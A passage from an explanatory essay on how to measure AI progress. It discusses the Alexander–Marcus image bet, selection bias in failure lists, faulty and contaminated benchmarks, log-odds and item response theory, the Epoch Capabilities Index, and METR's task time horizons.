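Alexander's original post also announced a $100 bet with a reader called Vitor, who doubted that image generators could learn compositionality, the ability to put the parts of a scene together as the prompt specifies, without a real model of the world. The bet used five prompts, such as an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. The best image model of June 2025 would get ten attempts at each prompt, and Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one attempt was right in every detail.

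Scott Alexander first claimed to have won his bet on AI image composition after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, based on images from Google's Imagen. Readers objected, and graders from the data-labelling company Surge AI passed only one of the three prompts he had counted. They also rejected DALL-E 3 in January 2024. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a user of the forum LessWrong gave Google's Imagen 3 four out of five, while Alexander gave it three. The bet ended in June 2025, when Alexander gave GPT-4o full marks and the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, confirmed that he had won. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts the history.

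| Date | Image model | Prompts passed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander), 4 (LessWrong user) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander) |

The ability arrived in September 2022 according to Alexander's first grading, but some time after January 2024 according to Surge AI's. Forecasters also had trouble judging when it would arrive. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% for a question that resolved No.

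The rule of ten attempts also matters. A model that draws each scene correctly in only one image out of ten has a 65% chance of passing any one prompt, and about a 77% chance of passing at least three out of five. It would probably have won the bet while getting 90% of its images wrong. (GPT-4o did much better than the terms required, since Alexander reports that all the winning images came on the first try.)

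In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but not the claim that AI had mastered compositionality. He argued that companies can train a model on variations of any known problem, so success on five prompts that had been public for three years is weak evidence of the general skill. Within minutes he found new prompts that GPT-4o failed. In one, he asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and GPT-4o got it wrong four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

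These failures don't show that GPT-4o had memorised the bet's prompts, because the new scene had more parts and much stranger ones. Alexander had also reported that GPT-4o failed a more complicated prompt of his own. Marcus's article contains some evidence against memorisation, because GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a scene about as complicated as those in the bet.

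Newer image models can handle more complicated scenes. Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut who rides a pelican on a bicycle, while a police car chases them. But this is one picture that Willison chose to share, and the model added an unrequested road sign.

### A test that would separate the two readings

If Alexander is right, the newer models improved at the general skill. If Marcus is right, they improved mostly on prompts like those in their training data. Testing the models on fresh prompts of the same kind and difficulty as the published ones would show which explanation is correct. Suppose an old model solves 30% of both the published and the fresh prompts, and a new model solves 90% of the published ones. If the new model also solves about 90% of the fresh ones, the improvement is general. If it solves 35%, nearly all of the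 apparent gain came from familiarity with the published prompts. If it solves 60%, about half of the gain carried over to fresh prompts.

For the test to be fair, somebody has to write the prompts before seeing how either model does, and keep every one, including those that turn out to be easy. Both models need the same settings and several attempts at each prompt, and the graders shouldn't know which model gave which answer. The prompts also have to be framed the same way for both models. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, an early retest of Marcus's examples, GPT-3 handled all of them well when the prompt set up a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking.

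Nobody in the dispute ran this test in full. Alexander tried a similar example alongside each of the GPT-2 prompts to see whether OpenAI had patched the originals. He concluded that it had not, but he wrote and graded these examples himself. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) wrote new prompts, and GPT-3 failed most of them. He described the prompts as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", and he left out about ten versions of one story that GPT-3 had got right.

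A change in a model's answer doesn't prove that the company patched the model to fix it. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (March 2022) noted that GPT-3, which had earlier responded to a question about a meaningless correlation with elaborate nonsense, now gave the same sensible answer every time. OpenAI might have trained the model on that question. But a general change in training could have had the same effect, and Davis and Marcus also found that the 2022 version's answers varied much less across their whole set of questions.

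The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as fixing a kind of error. If a model's failure rate in physical reasoning falls from 50% to 5%, Marcus can say that the model still makes that kind of error, and Alexander can say that it makes it 90% less often.

### A list that always reads zero

Retesting old failures exaggerates progress, but replacing them with new ones hides it. The second observer of the twenty tasks saw no change because he listed only the tasks system C failed. If a critic publishes ten new failures every year, the models score zero out of ten each time, however much they have improved. The bet Marcus offered on GPT-4 had the same weakness, because he would win as long as two determined people could find enough mistakes. Human projection may make such lists especially convincing, since critics tend to pick tasks that people find easy.

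A list of failures is more informative if it includes the number of attempts it took to find them. If a model fails 20% of fresh prompts, a critic needs about 50 prompts to find ten failures. If it fails 2%, the critic needs about 500. Both searches produce a list of ten, even though the second model fails a tenth as often. Marcus accepts this in principle. He expected fewer glaring errors per attempt from GPT-4 than from GPT-3, and in 2025 he wrote that failures would be much harder to find once AI reached human-level generality. His lists would have measured pace if he had also counted every prompt he tried, including the ones the models passed.

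### Benchmarks built to defeat current systems

Benchmark builders also choose tasks that AI systems fail, with good reason, since this delays saturation. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions because the best models had scored above 90% on older tests such as MMLU. The organisers tried each question on leading models, rejected those the models answered correctly, and had experts review the rest.

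The models therefore scored low at launch partly because the organisers had removed the questions on which AI matched the experts. Those scores alone don't measure how far AI was from expert knowledge. Some of the first gains after launch are also likely to be false, for the same reason as in the 100-task example.

*KMMMU* (2026) describes an even stricter filter for a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images. Its builders ran four models in turn and removed every question that any of them solved, which cut 68,214 questions to 3,466, or about 5%. Repeated filtering keeps fewer tasks that a model failed only by chance. In the example with 50 tasks at 90% and 50 at 10%, the same model would solve about 10% of the tasks that it had failed four times in a row, compared with 18% after one failure. That is still higher than the zero it scored on those tasks during filtering.

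When a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one, the best score immediately drops from near the top to near the bottom. Someone who follows only the hardest current test will see low scores every year and may conclude that AI isn't improving. Progress is visible in the scores within each benchmark, or when old and new models take both tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that models outscored people on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, in less than eighteen months.

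In Esposito and Zhang's model, each replacement benchmark costs more than the last because fewer people can write questions hard enough to distinguish between the best AI systems. How long a benchmark lasts is a poor measure of pace, since it also depends on how far beyond current systems the builders set the difficulty.

### Faulty questions and false plateaus

A filter that keeps only the questions models fail also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, and models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter leaves 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. This raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to about 21%, and reviewers have to catch those that remain.

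Humanity's Last Exam contained many errors. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project by Alibaba, which also develops AI models, confirmed only 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the corrections concerned only the worked solution, not the question or the answer. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or the answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those items, they made up about a quarter of the benchmark. A separate review in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found 16 wrong or unphysical answers among 99 physics questions.

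Faulty questions make progress seem to have stopped. On a benchmark of 100 questions, of which 20 have wrong answer keys, a model that solves 75% of the sound questions scores 60, one that solves 95% scores 76, and one that solves them all scores 80. The score can't rise any further, so an observer may believe that AI is stuck on the hardest fifth of the subject. A list of the questions the model still fails would reinforce that mistake, because every question on it is faulty.

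In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks marked by automated tests. The company examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a flawless programmer would score about 84% if their tests rejected every correct solution.

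Errors also affected FrontierMath. In June 2026, Epoch AI's corrected version addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems and reduced Tier 4, the hardest set, from 50 problems to 43. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% on the original set in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026. Part of that rise could come from the corrections. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model as good as Astra would have scored about 57% on the original set, so most of the improvement would still have been visible.

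People usually look for faults in a test by checking the questions that models fail. This is efficient, but it mostly finds errors that lower the models' scores. When a wrong answer key matches the models' mistake, the answer is marked correct and nobody checks it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked the multiple-choice questions in its statistics exams that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) inspected 27 items on which every ordinary generative model it tested disagreed with the reference answer. Some of those references were wrong, including a set of solutions that had all miscopied the same fraction, while in other cases the choice was a matter of taste.

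### Leaked questions and false gains

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises scores. Suppose a model can solve 40 out of 100 questions, and its successor is no better but has seen the answers to 30 of them. The successor gets those 30 right, plus 40% of the other 70, for a score of 58. The 18-point gain doesn't reflect any improvement in ability, and unlike a gain from luck, it doesn't go away when somebody reruns the test.

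Contamination can hide progress once every new model has been trained on the leaked questions. If 30 of a test's 100 questions have leaked and every model gets those right, a model that can solve 40% of such questions without having seen them scores 30 plus 40% of the other 70, or 58. If the next model can solve 60%, it scores 72, a gain of 14 points when the true gain was 20.

Both problems can affect the same benchmark. OpenAI also found in its audit that leading models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench Verified problems, and it concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. A model that has memorized the published solution may pass a faulty test that rejects other correct solutions. A rising score near the top of such a benchmark may therefore reflect memorization more than improved programming ability.

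### Checks for any list of tasks

- Find out how each task got onto the list. If its author chose it because a certain model had failed, that model's zero is not a measurement. Run the old model again and compare the new one with the second result.

- Where nobody can rerun the old model, multiply the number of failed tasks by its success rate on a full set of similar ones. With 20 failures and a success rate of 30%, luck alone could account for up to six of the new successes on average.

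- Look for tasks that the old model solved. A list without any can't show whether the new model got worse at something.

- For a list of new failures, ask how many prompts its author tried and whether anybody else graded the answers.

- Compare the date when the tasks became public with the date of the model's training data. If the tasks came first, a result on fresh or private tasks of similar difficulty is worth more than another result on the old ones.

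- When scores stop rising below 100%, see whether an expert has checked the remaining failures, and some of the successes too.

- Make sure that both scores come from the same version of the benchmark, with the same number of attempts per task.

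## Putting benchmark scores on a common scale

Most people measure the improvement between two scores on a sound benchmark by subtracting one percentage from the other. This works reasonably well in the middle of the benchmark's range, but it misleads near 0% and 100%. It also doesn't help once the benchmark has saturated and a harder one has replaced it.

### Percentage points, error rates and log-odds

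Suppose the best score on one benchmark rises from 10% to 20%, and the best score on another rises from 90% to 95%. In percentage points, the first gain is twice as large. Measured by the proportional drop in error rate, the second is much larger, at one half compared with one ninth. In log-odds, the two gains are nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.75.

For a success rate p, the formula is:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

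A system that succeeds half the time has log-odds of 0. A success rate of 73% corresponds to log-odds of 1, 88% to 2 and 95% to 3, while 27%, 12% and 5% correspond to −1, −2 and −3. Each doubling of the odds adds 0.69 to the log-odds.

| Change in score | Percentage points | Fall in error rate | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 2% | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 2% | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 11% | 0.81 |
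| 50% to 60% | 10 | 20% | 0.41 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 50% | 0.70 |

The choice of scale can also determine whether progress seems to be accelerating. In the invented example of 20 tasks, the yearly gain rose from 20 to 35 percentage points, and the yearly reduction in the error rate grew from 22% to 50%. In log-odds, the gains were 1.35 and 1.47, so progress looks nearly steady.

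Suppose a series of models starts at a score of 2% and gains exactly 1 in log-odds every year. The scores in the following years are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Someone who counts percentage points sees gains of 3, 7, 15 and 23 points, and then 23, 15, 7 and 3. She would probably report an acceleration followed by a slowdown, although the yearly gain in log-odds stayed the same. Near the bottom of a benchmark, large differences in ability produce only small differences in score, which is called a floor effect. When this happens near the top, it is called a ceiling effect.

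Log-odds correct for this squeezing, but they also magnify noise. On a test of 100 questions, a lucky guess that raises a score from 98 to 99 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, as much as going from 50 to 67. Scores of exactly 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting its index.

The real floor and ceiling of a benchmark may also differ from 0% and 100%. Random guessing gets 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and wrong answer keys lower the ceiling. The usual correction is:

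corrected score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On the four-option test, a rise from 28% to 40% is a gain of 0.54 in log-odds before the correction. The corrected scores are 4% and 20%, a gain of 1.79. If faulty questions limit a benchmark to 90%, a rise from 80% to 88% is a gain of 0.61 before the correction and 1.70 after it. Ignoring either limit makes progress look too slow. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the limit, and for many benchmarks nobody has checked how many questions are faulty.

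### Scoring rules that make progress look sudden

All-or-nothing scoring gives credit only for a completely correct answer, so it can make steady improvement on a task with many steps look like a jump. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model has the same independent chance of getting each step right, and one mistake fails the task.

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
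|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | | |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 24.1 | 1.5 |

The success rate on each step rises by 10 percentage points from one model to the next, but an observer who looks only at finished tasks sees almost no progress for the first three models and then a burst. The gains are much more even in log-odds, but using log-odds only helps if the benchmark has enough tasks to measure such low success rates. With 100 tasks, the first model would usually score zero, and the second would score zero a little more than half the time.

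Some researchers have reported that language models suddenly acquire certain abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, once they reach a certain size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argues that many of these jumps came from scoring rules that gave no credit for partly correct answers. When Schaeffer and his colleagues scored the same kind of output with rules that gave partial credit, the improvement looked smooth.

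Later work suggests that this doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models stayed at chance level on some tasks until their general error in predicting text fell below a threshold. The pattern remained with a continuous scoring rule.

A sudden rise in finished tasks can still be a sudden rise in usefulness, even if the underlying ability grew steadily, because someone who needs a correct sum or a working program gets little from an answer that is nearly right. But scores on an all-or-nothing benchmark are weak evidence of the pace of progress, since they can jump without progress speeding up and stay at zero while ability improves.

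### Item response theory

Log-odds make gains on one benchmark more comparable with each other, but they can't show how scores on different benchmarks compare. If a new model gets 40% on a hard test and last year's model got 90% on an easy one, comparing the models requires working out how much harder the hard test is. Item response theory, the method behind most modern exams, does this by putting ability and difficulty on a common scale, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains.

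The simplest version, the Rasch model, has one number for each test taker's ability (θ) and one for each question's difficulty (b). The log-odds of a correct answer are the difference between them, θ − b. A test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if ability is 1 unit above difficulty and 12% if it is 2 units below.

Some questions separate strong and weak test takers more sharply than others, so a common extension adds a third number, the question's discrimination (a), which multiplies the difference:

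chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Raising a question's discrimination from 1 to 2 raises the chance of a correct answer from 73% to 88% for a test taker 1 unit above the question's difficulty, and lowers it from 12% to 2% for one 2 units below. The question then gives more information about test takers close to its difficulty and less about those far from it, whose results are nearly certain in advance.

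The method can compare two models that have never taken the same test if a third model has taken both of their tests. Suppose model P scores 73% on test X and model Q scores 73% on test Y, while model R scores 88% on X and 50% on Y. For simplicity, treat each test as one large question with a discrimination of 1, and set the difficulty of X to 0. Then R's 88% on X puts its ability at 2, and P's 73% puts P at 1. Since R got 50% on Y, the difficulty of Y must also be 2. Q scored 73% on Y, so its ability is 3, two units above P's. The formula predicts that Q would get about 95% on X and P about 27% on Y.

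This comparison depends on R's scores. If R had seen some of the answers to X during training, it might have scored 95% instead of 88%. R's estimated ability and Y's estimated difficulty would then both be 3, and Q's estimated ability would rise to 4. Q would seem to have improved on P by three units instead of two, even though neither model's results had changed. With many linking models, one inflated score matters much less, but contamination that affects most of them would still stretch the scale.

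### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, looking for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce all the known scores. The method does not use the models' release dates, sizes or makers, so it does not automatically rate newer models higher. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks, a number that changes as the group adds new ones.

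Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. One point is a twentieth of the distance between the two models. The change in test score that corresponds to one point varies with the benchmark. Epoch gives the example of ARC-AGI, an abstract-reasoning benchmark, and WeirdML, a programming benchmark, which have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but different discriminations, meaning that their scores rise at different rates as models become more capable.

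| Ability on the index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A series of models would need to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that would take two and a half years on WeirdML and less than one on ARC-AGI. The same models would therefore seem to improve suddenly to someone who followed only ARC-AGI and gradually to someone who followed only WeirdML.

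Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, such as o1, came out. These models reason in steps before answering. For frontier models without this kind of reasoning, the rate was 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI split the data at April 2024 and found a rate of about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after it, which is the basis for the claim that progress became about 90% faster. Ho and colleagues originally used a scale with different units, and their rate of 0.55 units a year converts to about 13 points.

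The index has no meaningful zero, so the percentage difference between two models' scores doesn't measure how much more capable one is than the other. GPT-5's score is 66% higher than that of the March 2023 GPT-4 on the scale that Ho and colleagues used (2.65 against 1.60), but only 19% higher on the current scale (150 against 126). The difference in points can still be useful for comparing one interval of progress with another.

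### What "90% faster" depends on

Changing the index's zero point or unit would not affect the claim that progress became 90% faster, because the ratio between 15 and 8 points a year would stay the same. Stretching or compressing only part of the scale could affect it. Suppose another index matched Epoch's up to 128 points, roughly the level of the frontier in April 2024, but each further point on Epoch's index added only half a point. The models would stay in the same order, but the rate after that date would be 7.5 points a year, slightly slower than the earlier 8.

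Benchmark scores alone can't show which of these two indices is right, because the rival could reproduce every score equally well if the curve that converts ability into scores were adjusted to match. Epoch's index uses the logistic curve in the formula above, so a given number of points always adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on a given benchmark. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index.

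If the formula fits the data, "90% faster" means that frontier models' log-odds of success on a typical benchmark rose nearly twice as fast as before. Scientific usefulness, economic value or intelligence in some broader sense may not have sped up by the same amount.

### The choice of benchmarks and the missing scores

The index reflects only the benchmarks that go into it, and Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The weighting is also partly accidental. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count about twice as much, even though the questions and the models' answers were the same.

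Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows that the choice of benchmarks can affect conclusions about pace. Three measures, including the main index and one built only from mathematics benchmarks, showed an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but a similar index built from WeirdML did not. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, unlike the conditions companies have recently trained models for. WeirdML's data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real acceleration. Epoch warns that the other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers, and that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

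An ideal index would use every model's score on every benchmark, but most of those scores don't exist. Ho and colleagues had results for about 19% of the 6,802 possible combinations of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Companies tend to publish the results that make their models look good, so the gaps are not random. Suppose a model performs like a 155 on programming and a 145 on everything else. If its maker publishes only the programming scores, the model will look like a 155 overall. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad.

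The computer fits all the numbers together, so a new score for one model can change the values of others. Globaia's dashboard, which draws on Epoch's data, lists GPT-4 at 122 points in March 2023, while Epoch's table based on its data of 1 September 2026 lists it at 126. The two figures presumably come from different editions of the index. Subtracting 122 from a recent model's score in Epoch's table would overstate the progress since GPT-4 by four points.

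Errors in a few old benchmarks can distort estimated rates of progress more than rankings of models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar ability scale to study how quickly AI services had become cheaper for a given level of ability. Ten benchmarks linked the older and newer models, and six of them showed patterns consistent with contamination. Leaving out those six barely changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But under two of the paper's three treatments of measurement error, it roughly halved the estimate of how much better models had contributed to the fall in prices. Under the third, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance. Zhu was estimating prices, but estimates of the rate of AI progress also depend on the spacing between models.

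### One number for many abilities

Ho and colleagues also assume that a single ability explains a model's results on every benchmark. They acknowledge that this is false but find it a useful approximation. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their index explained 81% of the variation in results on average. Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

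Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked at whether AI models have something like the general factor that psychologists find in human test scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation between people. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation between 19 AI models on five benchmarks. The share on four benchmarks was 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024.

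This could mean that AI models are becoming more specialised, so that one number describes them less well. However, the 64% comes from only four models, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. The comparison over time is also hard to interpret. A sample that mixes weak old models with strong new ones will show a large general factor simply because the new ones are better at nearly everything. If all the models are about equally strong overall, specialised differences will account for more of the variation between their scores.

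If abilities grow at different rates, how fast the index rises depends on its mix of benchmarks. Suppose models gain 20 points a year in programming and 5 in understanding images. An index that gave the two equal weight would rise by 12.5 points a year, while one that gave programming three times the weight would rise by about 16. Both averages would be correct, but they would be poor forecasts for someone who needs a model to read X-rays, because that depends on understanding images, the slower-growing ability.

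Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. A model with a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as Epoch would expect from a model with a general index of 160, even if its own general index is 155. Because Epoch scales these indices to match the general one, their average levels can't show whether AI is better at mathematics than at software engineering.

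### How precise the index is at the frontier

On Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, the highest value in the frontier trend belongs to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.5 points, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. Epoch AI's intervals for these models are about 6 points wide, which corresponds to around five months of progress at 14 points a year. A difference of less than a point is too small to show which model is better. (Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, since some of the uncertainty concerns the scale itself and moves both models in the same direction.)

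GPT-5.1 scores 149.6 points, with an interval only 2.3 points wide, partly because its score is close to that of GPT-5, which Epoch fixes at 150. The intervals describe each model's position relative to the two fixed models, so they tend to be wider for models that score far above or below those two.

Saturation adds to the problem. The formula and the ARC-AGI figures above give an expected score of 98.4% for a model at 165 points and 99.4% for one at 170. Those five points of ability raise the score by only 1 percentage point, while going from 145 to 150 raises it by 24 percentage points. A handful of faulty questions could easily hide such a small difference. Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for every model in the index, so it can place new frontier models only as long as people keep building hard enough tests.

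### Getting more out of saturated benchmarks

Models that solve the same questions may still solve them in different ways, and some researchers have tried to use those differences to estimate the models' ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) reported a test of this idea in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. The researchers treated the questions that the three best models of one half-year had all answered correctly as a saturated benchmark. They then had an AI judge compare pairs of transcripts of newer models' correct answers, including the reasoning and tool use. They used these comparisons to predict the newer models' ability on the harder questions, which the judge had not seen.

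For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26. Assuming that every new model was as good as the average earlier one gave an error about 5.3 times as large. That baseline is easy to beat because new models are usually better than old ones, but it fairly reflects how little one can learn from a saturated score. Rating each transcript separately worked less well, as did using simple features such as answer length.

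The method is least reliable when the way AI models work changes. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. In earlier half-years, comparing pairs of transcripts also did no better than the simple assumption in several mathematics and science tests. Someone relying on the method would have missed part of the progress just when Epoch's index shows the frontier beginning to rise faster. Companies often withhold their models' full reasoning, and hiding it made the predictions clearly worse in three of the four fields.

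### Which scale suits which question

The share of tasks solved is the right measure of how much more of a fixed set of tasks a system can finish. For that purpose, a rise from 10% to 11% is worth about as much as a rise from 90% to 91%. If staff have to correct every failure, the error rate matters more. A rise from 98% to 99% adds little to the number of finished tasks but halves the number of corrections.

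Log-odds are better for comparing gains at different points on the same benchmark, and for checking whether an apparent acceleration or slowdown comes from a floor or ceiling effect. Scores need to be corrected for guessing and faulty questions before conversion, and results within a few questions of 0% or 100% are too noisy to rely on heavily. On a benchmark with all-or-nothing scoring, partial credit is often the only way to distinguish models that finish almost none of the tasks.

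An index is useful for comparing models released several years apart, when no single benchmark can measure both. Both values should come from the same edition of the index and include their uncertainty intervals. Few people know what a gain of 14 points means, so it also helps to convert the values into expected scores on a familiar benchmark, using the curves that Epoch AI publishes. The index doesn't show how large a task a model can handle. Researchers measure that by how long the same task takes a skilled person.

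## Measuring ability by how long tasks take people

A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR introduced this measure in March 2025. It puts different models on one scale, from GPT-2, with a horizon of about two seconds, to models that can finish a day's work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's chart of time horizons the most famous in AI.

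According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the hours on the chart measure how long tasks take people. Many people misread them as how long an AI system can work by itself. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them and finish in an hour.

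### From timed tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the quickest, picking the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Converting data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs much faster on graphics chips takes eight hours. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks (METR, 2026).

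METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt it. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. In a note by Thomas Kwa on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that using ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer.

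METR then runs each AI model on every task, currently six times, and software marks each run as a success or a failure. (Reviewers check suspicious runs.) Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human minutes)

This method resembles item response theory, but it measures a task's difficulty by human working time instead of the AI models' results. The number a is the model's log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task's length doubles. The model has a 50% chance of success when the log-odds are 0, which happens when log₂(human minutes) equals a/b.

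Suppose a model has a = 4.2 and b = 0.6. Then a/b is 7, and its 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. A success rate of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2 to the power of (4.2 − 1.39)/0.6, or about 26 minutes.

| Human time for the task | Log-odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 2.4 | 92% |
| 26 minutes | 1.39 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 128 minutes | 0 | 50% |
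| 256 minutes | −0.6 | 35% |
| 512 minutes | −1.2 | 23% |

The horizon is therefore only one point in a gradual decline in success as tasks get longer. This model fails about a third of tasks half as long as its horizon, and it still solves almost a quarter of tasks four times as long as its horizon.

### The dispute over the 50% bar

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, the result caused some alarm online. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar. He argued that unreliability is the main problem with generative AI and that a chart of 50% success doesn't address it. He also pointed out that the same tasks would leave much more room for improvement if METR required 80% or 95% success.

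Marcus is right about the level. On the example curve, a model that succeeds at two-hour tasks half the time reaches 95% success only on four-minute tasks, and 99% only on 38-second tasks. METR similarly notes that some work isn't worth automating below a 98% success rate, and that people can't necessarily hand a model every task shorter than its horizon.

The required success rate affects the measured rate of progress much less than it affects the horizon itself. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but that both doubled about every seven months. In the example, if the next model has a = 5.4 and the same b, its 50% horizon is 512 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 103 minutes. Both have quadrupled because b has not changed.

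The two horizons grow at different rates if b changes. Suppose the new model reaches the same 50% horizon of 512 minutes, but with a b of 0.45. Its 80% horizon is then about 60 minutes, which is 2.3 times the old one, while the 50% horizon has grown by a factor of 4. Someone who looked only at the 50% horizon would overestimate how quickly AI was becoming reliable.

METR's published 80% horizons are not a good check on this, because they come from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizons. If a model starts solving more of the very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at short tasks. METR's later analysis of such modelling choices (2026) suggests the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, but it couldn't rule out anything from no change to 50% longer.

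To measure a model's 99% time horizon, the length of task it can complete 99% of the time, METR thinks it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than its whole suite contains. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, a flawless model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

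People don't reach these levels on the same tasks either. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human attempts, they got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low, partly because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to a task they were more likely to finish. An AI model with a horizon above 1.5 hours therefore hasn't necessarily overtaken professionals.

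### A constant chance of failure

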